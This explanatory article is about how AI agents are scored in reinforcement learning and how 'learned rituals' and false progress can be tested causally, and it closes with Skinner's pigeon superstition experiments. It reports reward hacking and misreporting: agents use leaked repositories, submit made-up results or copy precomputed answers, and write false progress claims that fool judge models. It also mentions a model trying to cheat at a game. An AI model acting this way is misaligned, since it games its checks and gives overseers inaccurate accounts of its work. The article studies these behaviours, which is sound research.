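# Learned rituals and false progress in AI agents

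## How AI agents are scored during training

A learned ritual is a pattern of actions that an AI agent repeats because it raised the agent's score during training, even though it does nothing for the task. False progress is the corresponding error in the score, where the estimated chance of success rises but the real chance does not. Both depend on how developers train agents, especially on what they use to measure success.

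An agent acts, observes the effect and uses what it observes to choose its next action. The agents discussed here have two parts, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes as the language model and the harness. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that prompts it, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Suppose such an agent has to fix a bug that makes a program give the wrong date at the end of February, causing one of the program's tests to fail. The agent opens the failing test, finds the function responsible, rewrites a line of it and submits the change. The full record of this attempt, with the reasoning, actions, tool calls and results, is a trace. The policy is the trained model viewed as a rule for choosing the next action or piece of text, given everything in the trace so far.

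In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. An evaluator scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. The procedure does not require anyone to know why an attempt scored well. A successful attempt may contain hundreds of actions, some essential and some useless, and deciding which to strengthen is the problem of credit assignment.

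### Reward, value and advantage

An agent learns from a score called the reward, r. In the usual set-up, which *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes formally, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives only at the end of the task. For the bug, r = 1 if all the tests pass after the agent submits its change, and r = 0 if any of them fails.

Three further quantities spread this single number over the steps of a trace. The state s is the history up to some point. The value of a state, V(s), is the average reward the policy would collect if it carried on from there many times over. When the reward is only ever 0 or 1, V(s) is simply the chance of success. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same average on the condition that the agent takes action a next. The advantage is the difference between the two:

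A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action was better than what the policy does on average in that state.

Suppose the agent in the example has a 0.3 chance of success when it starts, 0.5 once it has found the faulty function and 0.9 once it has rewritten the line. The agent receives no reward along the way, so if each action has only one possible result, an action's value equals the value of the state it leads to. Finding the function therefore has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and rewriting the line has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

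These definitions refer to true averages, which nobody knows. In practice, a learned model estimates the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and its estimates can be wrong. V(s) is also only the chance of earning the reward, which comes from the tests. If the tests do not cover leap years, even a perfect value estimate would give the chance of passing the tests, not the chance of real success. Real success here means that the program now gives correct dates, regardless of any evaluator's output.

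### Automatic checks on the result

The simplest evaluator is a program that checks the outcome by running tests, comparing a number with the known answer, or looking up whether the right record is now in a database. Developers prefer such checks when possible. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses rule-based verifiers or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

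A good check takes work to write. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every training task's checking program to return 0 on the initial state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. For a bug fix, the equivalent would be a test suite that fails on the original code and passes on a known good fix. These requirements cover only two of the many states in which an attempt could end, so the developers added a second stage to assess whether the check captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

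Even a sound check on an agent's result does not show how the agent reached it. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports that it gave its agents' sandboxes a GitHub access token so that they could make more requests to the site. The token also accidentally gave agents access to the team's private repositories, where they could find the solutions to their tasks. A test suite gives a copied solution the same reward as one the agent worked out.

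### Learned value estimates

A final check gives one number per trace, often after hours of work. Developers can get a signal for each action by training a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished trace. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best-known algorithm that does this.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the algorithm turns the critic's predictions into credit. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the algorithm relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the credit for an action is the change in the estimate immediately after it, and only the last action's credit is calculated from the actual reward. At λ = 1, the credit is the final reward minus the estimate before the action, so later estimates don't affect it. For the bug-fixing attempt, with the same three estimates and two possible endings, the credits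 are as follows.

| Action | Tests pass, λ = 0 | Tests pass, λ = 1 | Tests fail, λ = 0 | Tests fail, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the function | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Rewrite the line | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Submit | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In the third column, the attempt failed, yet the first two actions earn positive credit because the critic's estimate rose after them, and all the negative credit goes to submitting. That may be fair if finding the function was useful and the mistake came later, but not if the critic was wrong to raise its estimate. Training the critic on the final results should eventually correct such errors, but until then the policy learns from them.

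Most training runs use a λ between these extremes, because a low λ makes the learning signal less noisy. Wei and colleagues used two settings in their experiments with agents working in a computer terminal. In the credit for the earliest actions on long traces, the final result had a weight of at least about 14% under one setting and 51% under the other, and the critic's intermediate predictions supplied the rest. Larger batches of attempts average out noise, but they do not remove the bias from a mistaken critic.

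### Group-based training

The alternative is to drop the critic and compare attempts with each other. The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and many of the experiments on learned habits use it or a close relative. It works like this:

1. The policy makes several separate attempts at the same task.
2. An evaluator gives each complete attempt a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
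4. Every piece of text that the model produced in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, and the update makes it more or less probable accordingly.

If the agent tries the date bug ten times and three attempts pass, the average score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each passing attempt has an advantage of roughly +1.5 and each failing one roughly −0.65. The group average serves the same purpose as the critic's opening estimate of 0.3, but it is calculated from actual results.

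The drawback is that every action in a trace gets the same credit. If one of the passing attempts also listed the same directory four times for no reason, those four commands get +1.5, just as the repair does. The method relies on useless actions appearing about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so that their credit cancels out over many groups. The K2 Team discards groups in which all the scores are equal, because they provide no training signal. It also discards any group where an infrastructure problem made an attempt fail, since a zero for a crashed sandbox would count against actions that had nothing to do with the crash.

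According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a critic is typically as large as the policy, and removing it roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training. Most open-source developers stopped using critics after January 2025, when DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. Critics are now attracting interest again because each extra attempt at a long agent task takes a lot of computation. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better with small batches and that GRPO matched or beat it with large ones. On terminal tasks, PPO led until the batch reached 2,048 traces, though each setting was run only once. Both methods are still in use, so both value estimates and group comparisons affect what agents learn.

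### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt. Researchers first built such models to check chains of mathematical reasoning, using labels from people or from trial continuations. In mathematics, it is fairly clear that each step should be judged on whether it is correct. Agents' actions are harder to label. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent clicks the wrong button on a website but loses almost nothing because it goes straight back. Another agent leaves the page where it has to post a comment because it must log in first, so a necessary step looks like a retreat.

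One approach trains a process reward model on two quantities, the chance of eventual success after a step and the change in that chance since the previous step. These are the Q-value and advantage from reinforcement learning under other names, so this kind of model is close to a critic. It can also guide a trained agent without changing the agent's policy, by scoring several candidate actions at each step and keeping the best. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small model trained on demonstrations scored 46.0 alone and 76.0 when the process reward model guided a wide search.

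Other step scorers follow a written list of criteria. *ABSeeker* (2026) concerns agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Its scorer receives each step together with a set of clues that lead to the correct answer. One attempt earned 1.8 at step 22 for discovering a correct clue, 0.2 at step 56 for abandoning the evidence it had gathered, and 0.0 at step 64 for a wrong final answer. Step 22 kept its credit even though the attempt failed, as the designers intended.

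DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, gives three reasons: a step is hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned step score "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to raise the score in ways the designers did not want. Step scores still appeal for training agents because a single result after dozens of actions provides little information to learn from. Some recent systems combine step scores with final results. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes step scores from a general-purpose model and adds them to the advantage in group-based training.

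### Judge models and tasks without a check

Much of the work people want from agents has no test suite. A market report or a spreadsheet can be good in many ways, and *Reward Engine* (2026) observes that such tasks come with no reward, so somebody has to construct one. People could grade the attempts, but not fast enough to keep up with training. For example, the K2 Team's agent for office work produced 2,048 traces per batch. The older solution was to train a reward model to imitate human preferences, which already puts a learned evaluator between the person and the policy.

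The common choice in 2026 is a judge model, a language model that rates an answer or a trace, usually against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). The judge decides on each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions into one reward. This extends reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the same network acts as both policy and judge for tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves it in both roles.

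The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks is blurry, and developers often mix evaluators within one kind of task. *K2-Horizon* gives the most complete public example. It describes a separate version of the model for each of five areas, all trained with group-based training.

| Area | What scores an attempt | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | A judge model compares the answer with a known correct one | 32 |
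| Tool use | A program checks the final state of a database, and a language model grades further points | 128 |
| Office work | A judge model inspects the finished files against the task's criteria | 32 |
| Reasoning | Rules for code, logic and multiple choice; a judge model as fallback in mathematics and science | 16 |
| Instruction following | A program checks formal constraints; a judge model handles the rest | 8 |

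A judge that compares an answer with a known correct one should make few mistakes. Deciding whether a slide deck is good is harder because the judge has much less to check it against. The first line of the table is therefore closer to an automatic check than the third, although a language model does the scoring in both. Developers of closed models publish less about their evaluators. OpenAI lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the things it improved to make GPT-6 Astra better aligned.

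Rewards can also include terms unrelated to finishing the task. The K2 Team subtracted points for malformed and repeated tool calls when training its office-work agent. Over the training, the reward after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the task score without penalties rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the gain in reward came from avoiding penalties. Nothing went wrong here, since the team wanted cleaner tool calls and got them, but the two sources of the gain can be told apart only because the team recorded both scores.

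Often there is no separate measure of whether an agent has made real progress. *Reward Engine* describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data show 78%. A simple automatic check passes because the file exists, and a judge model that rates the report as a whole may pass it too. The same problem could affect the bug-fixing agent. For example, it might add a confident comment above the rewritten line, then run a test that was already passing. The estimated chance of a correct fix could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 after the comment and to 0.9 after the test, while the real chance stays at 0.5. If this happens in thousands of attempts, training might turn the comment and the pointless test into habits.

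## What counts as a ritual, and how to test for one

The comment and the extra test in the bug-fixing example are rituals only if they raise the score and the repair would have been just as likely to work without them. To test this, an experimenter has to make the agent add them on some tasks, prevent it from adding them on others, and compare both the scores and how often the repairs work.

### Definition

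Call the pattern b, the evaluator's score S, and real success Y, which equals 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The notation do(b) means that an experimenter forces the pattern in, and do(no b) means that the experimenter removes it. E stands for the average over many tasks and attempts. The pattern has two effects:

Δ_S = E[S | do(b)] − E[S | do(no b)]

Δ_Y = E[Y | do(b)] − E[Y | do(no b)]

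The pattern is a ritual if training made it frequent, Δ_S is above zero, and Δ_Y is zero or negative. For the comment in the bug-fixing example, Δ_S = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and Δ_Y = 0.

When the score is an estimate of the chance of success, Δ_S − Δ_Y is the amount of false progress the pattern causes. A useful pattern can also cause false progress without being a ritual. For example, a habit that adds 5 points to real success and 20 points to the estimate causes 15 points of false progress.

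The condition about training needs separate evidence of how often the model performed the pattern before and after that training, because a model may have picked up a phrase from human writing long before anyone rewarded it.

Both effects also depend on the policy, the evaluator and the tasks. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of an intervention at a single decision point, given the trace so far, and then averages over groups of similar points. In its experiments with customer-service, tool-use and coding agents, the effects varied substantially with the agent's action and state. A pattern that helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones could therefore have an overall effect of zero.

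### Why traces are not enough

Comparing existing traces that contain the pattern with traces that don't is a weaker test than the experiment, because whatever led the agent to perform the pattern may also have affected the result.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the same 500 software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. A simple explanation is that the models differ in many other ways and that hard issues lead to both more testing and more failure, which is more plausible than testing being harmful.

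The researchers then changed the prompts. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues when asked not to write test files, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the opposite direction from the comparison between models.

Scores have the same problem. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model then appeared to penalise starting with a vowel, and the apparent penalty grew with the number of typos. Using their own causal method, they also found a much weaker preference for long answers in several leading reward models than simple comparisons show. They suggest that this well-known preference may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

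### Forcing a pattern in or out

The simplest intervention is an instruction in the prompt, but agents don't always follow it. Chen and colleagues' agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. An instruction can also change other parts of the agent's behaviour.

Sawarni and colleagues instead intervene inside the trace. Whenever the agent reaches an eligible decision, their software records the proposed action and the history, then randomly chooses whether to intervene. The agent then continues, and this can happen several times in the same trace. Their interventions were reviews of tool calls and hostile messages, but an experimenter could use the same design to insert or block a suspected ritual.

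Another option is to replay a trace up to a chosen step, change something and let the agent continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents by deleting one of ten retrieved documents. Everything before the deletion is identical, so any systematic change afterwards comes from the deletion.

A replay needs a comparison, because an agent that restarts from the middle of a task may do better or worse by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo. It replays the agent's original action through the same mechanism and compares five fresh continuations of that action with five continuations of the changed version. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how results can mislead without a placebo, using a constructed four-step chain of decisions in which the first step has no connection to the outcome and the second is decisive. In a run that achieved the best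 possible outcome, 1, redrawing either step and letting the later steps run afresh lowered the average outcome by 0.5. The irrelevant step looked as important as the decisive one because the original run had been lucky and the reruns, on average, were less so. With a placebo, the effects would be 0 for the irrelevant step and −0.45 for the decisive one.

The main pitfall is that removing a pattern can put the model in an unfamiliar situation. If an agent ended every attempt with a summary across thousands of training tasks, a trace with the summary removed is unlike anything in its training. Its performance might fall for that reason alone, which would make a ritual look useful. Cutting a model's reasoning short to see whether the answer changes carries the same risk.

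Unnatural edits can also hide a real effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail completely. They also found that removed ideas often came back a few sentences later. An agent that cannot write its checklist at step 10 may write it at step 12, in which case the arm meant to exclude the checklist still contains it.

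The best remedy is usually to redraw the model's action until it does something other than b, then check that b does not return. Mahale points out that this fails if the policy always chooses the same action, because every redraw returns that action and the estimated effect is zero, however important the step is. For a habit that appears in nearly every trace, the experimenter may have to briefly train two copies of the model, one with the pattern and one without, so that training covers both situations.

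A language model that rewrites a passage to remove one feature tends to fix typos and change the tone as well. For text that only the evaluator reads, Reber and colleagues address this by having the model rewrite the passage a second time to put the feature back, then comparing the two rewritten versions. Because both versions have been rewritten, the side effects tend to cancel out.

### A worked example

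The numbers in this example are invented. A team notices that its bug-fixing agent ends most attempts by re-running a test that has already passed and writing a summary that calls the fix verified. The team randomly assigns 200 tasks to be done with this ending and 200 without it. A judge model rates each attempt, and hidden tests check whether the bug is fixed.

| Measure | With the pattern | Without it | Difference | 95% interval |
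|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the attempt | 78% | 61% | +17 points | +8 to +26 |
| Hidden tests pass | 52% | 52% | 0 points | −10 to +10 |

The interval for a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with n tasks in each arm, extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the hidden tests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) = 0.098, or about 10 points either way. The pattern clearly raises the judge's score, but the experiment cannot rule out that it also raises real success by 8 points, which would make it a useful habit.

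The team can already conclude that the judge overstates the benefit. The difference between arms is 17 points larger when measured by the judge than by the hidden tests. The interval for this gap runs from about 4 to 30 points, or is narrower if the judge tends to pass attempts that work. So 200 tasks per arm are enough to show false progress but too few to show that the pattern is a ritual.

Narrowing the second interval to plus or minus 3 points requires about 2,100 tasks per arm (1.96² × 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 / 0.03²). The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so an interval about a third as wide needs more than ten times as many. No sample can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so the team should decide in advance how small an effect it would ignore.

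Running the same tasks in both arms can considerably reduce the number of attempts needed. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of 500 issues, as many as before, although 27 issues went from unsolved to solved and 27 from solved to unsolved. The 95% interval for the difference was 2.8 points either way. Treating the two sets of attempts as unrelated would have widened it to about 5.6 points either way. If the same share of tasks changed result, the invented team would need about 460 tasks, each attempted in both arms, for an interval of 3 points either way. Even so, Chen and colleagues' intervals for the two models asked not to write tests include losses of about 6 points, and they say their results do not establish that the conditions are equally effective.

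*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a similar result from a real experiment. Two web agents used the same model but had different instructions: one reasoned plainly about its problems, and the other used confident language and played them down. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but two judge models overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. The comparison used only 50 tasks, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in true success. A second experiment avoided this weakness by rewriting the reasoning in finished traces while leaving the actions and observations unchanged, so true success could not change. Two of the judges passed 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed attempts when the rewritten reasoning falsely claimed progress. Neither the confident style nor the false claims were a learned ritual, because the first came from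 a prompt and the second from rewriting, but both had the effects that define one.

### How rituals differ from other behaviour

| Behaviour | Effect on the score | Effect on real success | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual | Positive | None or negative | Training made the pattern frequent |
| Inert habit | None | None | Often a leftover from earlier training |
| Useful habit | Usually positive | Positive | The agent does worse without it |
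| Reasonable exploration | Varies | Positive on average | Most individual attempts may gain nothing |
| Tampering with tests | Positive | Usually none or negative | It changes or bypasses the measurement |
| Flattery | Positive | None or negative | It follows the evaluator's opinions |

An inert habit may once have been a ritual. For example, an agent may learn to write long summaries because they raise its score from a judge. If developers then replace that judge with one whose scores don't depend on the summaries, the agent may keep writing them.

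Exploration is easy to misjudge from a single trace. If the bug-fixing agent opens a file that turns out to be irrelevant, that action achieves nothing, but the agent could not have known beforehand. The fair test is whether opening such files helps on average in similar situations. During training, a failed experiment may also teach the policy something that helps only in later tasks, so an intervention within one task would not detect that benefit.

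Tampering is a form of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) defines as gaining a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted made-up results with an empty file. The broader definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers any high-scoring behaviour that developers or users did not intend, so it would include most rituals.

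Rituals and hacks still overlap only partly. An agent can hack an evaluation once, without having been trained into a habit. Some hacks also produce correct results. In another of Thaman's examples, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, and the grader marked the task as correct. Copying made a correct answer more likely, so it was a hack but not a ritual.

A ritual requires no knowledge of how the evaluation works. An agent may add a confident comment simply because similar comments appeared in high-scoring attempts. Changing what the agent can exploit helps to distinguish this from deliberate tampering. When Thaman made his test environments harder to exploit, for example by removing access to the answer files, exploits fell by 88%. Removing that access would have no obvious effect on a habit of writing confident comments.

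Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, can also become frequent through training and raise the score without helping. But its content depends on the listener. A flattering agent changes its answer if the user states the opposite opinion, whereas an agent with a ritual summary writes much the same summary for everyone. Some behaviour fits both descriptions, such as opening every reply by praising the user's question.

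### Hard cases

Re-running tests that already passed is useful if the agent has edited the code since the last run, because the edit may have broken something. It can also help if the tests give inconsistent results. If nothing has changed and the tests always give the same result, another run provides no new information. The experiment should therefore group the cases by what happened before the run, because an average over all repeated tests would mix sensible precautions with possible rituals.

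A checklist may help the agent remember a requirement, or it may only look thorough to a judge. An experiment with three arms can separate these effects: no checklist, the agent's own checklist, and an equally long checklist of items unrelated to the task. If both checklists raise the score but neither raises real success, the higher score comes from how the checklist looks. The form of a text doesn't reliably show what it does for the agent. Across five of Chen and colleagues' models, the agents' test files contained 44,196 statements that printed values from the running program and only 8,796 that checked a condition. A file that tests almost nothing can still show the agent how the program behaves.

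Suppose an agent always checks that it has a backup before changing a database, and this saves one task in 200. The check raises the success rate by half a percentage point, so it is not a ritual, but an ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss the effect. More than a third of 200-task samples would contain no case in which the check mattered. At the success rates in the invented example, narrowing the interval around the estimated effect to half a point either way would take about 77,000 tasks per arm. A better test is to create tasks in which the backup is missing, measure how much the check helps there, and multiply by how often backups are missing in practice.

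**A pattern can be useful just by prompting a good next step.** The sentence "I should check the leap-year rule" doesn't fix anything itself, but it may lead the agent to check the rule and find the mistake. Mahale distinguishes a step's direct effect, with all later actions held fixed, from its total effect, which includes the changes it causes in later actions. The definition of a ritual uses the total effect, so this sentence counts as a useful habit. Its usefulness depends on the agent's policy. If further training teaches the agent to check the rule without the sentence, the sentence becomes inert, or a ritual if the judge still rewards it.

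An action that provides no information can still change what an agent does next, so an empty tool result doesn't prove that the action had no effect. Gerson and Aditya studied o3 playing a large version of noughts and crosses against a program, with the option of paying for hints or cheating. In some runs, the model tried to read its opponent's code but got only an error message. The researchers ran 20 continuations from just before an action and 20 from just after it, and compared how often each set led to cheating. The failed attempt to read the code made cheating more likely, though they tested only four traces this way and could not explain the effect.

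### Whose sense of progress is false

A score can rise in one place and not in another, so a claim of false progress has to specify whose estimate is wrong.

The test for a **value model** compares its estimates before and after the pattern with how often the policy succeeds from each point. If the estimate rises after a comment, but the policy succeeds about equally often in 100 fresh continuations from just before the comment and 100 from just after it, the value model is wrong about the comment. Grading only the final result of the whole attempt could not reveal this error.

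For a **judge model**, the test compares its verdicts with an independent measure, such as hidden tests. The important figure is how many failed attempts the judge passes with and without the pattern.

For a **user**, the only direct evidence comes from people. Researchers would have to show them the agent's messages with and without the pattern, ask how likely it is that the task was done properly, and then check whether it was. A judge trained on human ratings might react to the pattern as users do, but that is only a prediction.

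Researchers can ask the agent itself to estimate its chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this before, during and after tasks, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. This suggests that the work done in between may not be a reliable guide to progress.

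An agent's remarks in a trace are weaker evidence than a probability it gives when asked, but they show when the optimism appears. In one attempt at an AI research task described in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its system averaged about 17 points and the baseline scored 3,395. It made its optimistic statements after changing code or starting a job, without checking that the change had worked. Showing that the changes were rituals would also require evidence that training made them frequent because an evaluator scored them highly.

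### Changing the evaluator or the rewards

The intervention test shows what a pattern does now. Three other tests provide evidence about why the agent performs it.

One test is to **change the evaluator**. If a pattern raises the score from one judge but not from another, and real success stays the same, the gain depends on what the first judge rewards. Researchers can rescore existing traces with little effort, or retrain the agent with the new judge and see whether the pattern becomes less common. The test can miss a ritual if the judges share a bias. *Gaming the Judge* compared nine models, and even some of the more resistant ones passed more failed attempts after the agent's reasoning was rewritten. Most of the nine were about equally accurate on the original traces, and their accuracy did not predict how easily the rewritten reasoning misled them. A program that checks only the final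 result is therefore a better second evaluator than another judge that reads the same text.

One test is to **stop rewarding the pattern**, which animal researchers call extinction. For the bug-fixing agent, the developers could delete the summary from each trace before the judge reads the trace, then continue training. If the agent then writes fewer summaries, the judge's score was probably reinforcing the habit. If the summaries continue, the result is hard to interpret, because they may be useful or there may be nothing to discourage them. In group-based training, a pattern that appears in every attempt gains no advantage or disadvantage of its own, because there is no attempt without it for comparison.

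A stricter version of the test penalises the old behaviour. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) simulated an agent that first learned to press a lever for a reward, over 100 to 2,000 trials. In the next 750 trials, the lever gave no reward, and pressing it meant giving up an average of 0.6 points from the alternative. The simulation measured how often the agent still pressed the lever at the end. Developers could test language models in the same way, by imposing a small penalty on the pattern and varying the amount of earlier training.

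The developers must also remove every other source of the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, one reward signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs on the same problems. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit. Its training data contained many examples of the words, so its behaviour gives little evidence about whether the habit would fade without reward.

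**A yoked control gives a second learner the same rewards as the first, at the same times, regardless of what the second does.** Only the first learner's actions determine the rewards. If only the first learner acquires a pattern, the pattern must depend on the link between action and reward, not on the rewards alone. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, each mouse served as its own control. Every eighth press of one lever gave the mouse a shock, and the researchers later replayed the timing of those shocks while the mouse had access to another lever that did not control them.

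Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the method to pairs of identical copies of a small language model. The copies played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward for choosing B and then A, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it chose. Across eight pairs, the copies whose choices affected their rewards chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games. Their twins chose it in 634, although all the copies had learned the sequence before the experiment.

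Identical copies solve a long-standing problem with yoked animals. The psychologist Russell Church pointed out that two animals differ from the start, and that the timing of events suits the animal whose behaviour produces it. Model copies start out the same, so only the experimental condition and chance can make them differ. But a yoked learner may still respond to other consequences. Schulz also deducted 0.2 points from both copies whenever they chose B first, and the yoked copies learned to avoid it, choosing A twice in 2,369 games. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* raises a related objection to experiments that reward animals for varying their behaviour. A yoked animal can repeat a single response and still receive rewards, so it does not experience the same periods when a particular response stops being rewarded.

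A yoked learner may also develop repeated patterns of its own, as pigeons reportedly did when food arrived on a timer. Such a pattern has no effect on the reward, so it counts here as an inert habit, however regularly the learner performs it.

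## Superstitious behaviour in pigeons and people

Pigeons that receive food on a timer often start to repeat particular movements between feedings, although the food would arrive whatever they did. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner compared these movements to card players' rituals for changing their luck. Other researchers have since repeatedly produced stereotyped behaviour in the same way. They disagree about its cause, and most of the detailed evidence since 1971 counts against Skinner's explanation.

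### Skinner's experiment

Skinner kept his pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it:

- One bird turned anticlockwise, two or three times between feedings.
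- One thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage.
- One tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar.
- Two swung the head and body from side to side like a pendulum.
- One made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

The other two birds showed no clear response. None of the movements had been noticeable before the timed feeding began.

Skinner's explanation relies on reinforcement, in which a reward makes the behaviour before it more frequent. If a bird happens to be turning when the hopper appears, it turns more often afterwards. It is then more likely to be turning at the next feeding, which strengthens the habit further. Psychologists commonly call this adventitious reinforcement, a term that Steele (2019) traces to Murray Sidman.

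The habit weakens each time the bird turns and no food follows, so the process should work only if the feedings are close together. Skinner found an interval of 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so. Once a bird had acquired a response, he could lengthen the interval, and in one case a bird kept responding at a high rate with two minutes between feedings.

Skinner fed one pigeon once a minute, and its sharp turn of the head gradually became a hop from the right foot to the left. After he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit nearly disappeared. The hopping returned when he resumed the timed feeding. After he stopped and later resumed the food a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never hopped again. This change is consistent with chance determining which response develops, but the evidence comes from a single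 bird.

A habit might also become tied to a signal by chance. In *A Second Type of Superstition in the Pigeon* (1957), W. H. Morse and Skinner occasionally rewarded pigeons for pecking a key, and from time to time changed the key's colour for a few minutes. The colour had no connection with when food was available, yet birds came to peck faster or more slowly under the occasional colour. Morse and Skinner attributed this to food having come, by chance, more often under one colour than the other.

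### Interim and terminal behaviour

For most of his birds, Skinner did not report when in the interval each movement happened. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded this in detail. Virginia Simmelhag watched the pigeons and pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behaviour, which gave the probability of each one in every second after a feeding. The experiment used three schedules:

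- On the fixed-time schedule, food came every 12 seconds, whatever the bird did.
- On the variable-time schedule, food came at irregular intervals of 3 to 21 seconds, about 8 seconds on average, again whatever the bird did.
- On the response-dependent schedule, food came when the bird first pecked a key after 12 seconds had passed.

Four birds went through both timed schedules, with 26 to 111 daily sessions on each and 64 feedings per session. Two of them then moved to the response-dependent schedule. Two other birds went through the response-dependent schedule but not the timed ones.

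In every case, the behaviour settled into a two-part pattern. Soon after eating, a bird performed what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, such as quarter turns, wing flapping, side-stepping along the wall or raising its beak to the ceiling. Later in the interval, it began a terminal response and usually continued it until the food came. The terminal response began six to eight seconds after the last feeding on the fixed schedule, and about two seconds after it on the variable schedule.

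The interim activities differed from bird to bird, but the terminal responses converged. On the fixed schedule, all four birds ended up pecking the wall that contained the food opening, and three did so on the variable schedule too. The fourth, Bird 29, kept its head in the food opening on the variable schedule and switched to pecking only after it moved to the fixed one.

This is hard to reconcile with accidental reinforcement, which should strengthen whatever the bird is doing when the food arrives. At first, three of the four birds had their heads in the food opening when food arrived, and they did this more often than anything else. Yet they later stopped abruptly and began pecking instead. Bird 49 switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked the wall before. By then it had received 448 feedings, probably most of them with its head in the opening. The interim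 activities are also hard to explain by accidental reinforcement, because they persisted although they rarely coincided with food.

The timing of the terminal response also followed the chance of food quite closely. The variable schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited just over 13 seconds would get no food for several more seconds. Two birds pecked slightly less around this point, and one of them briefly went back to making quarter turns.

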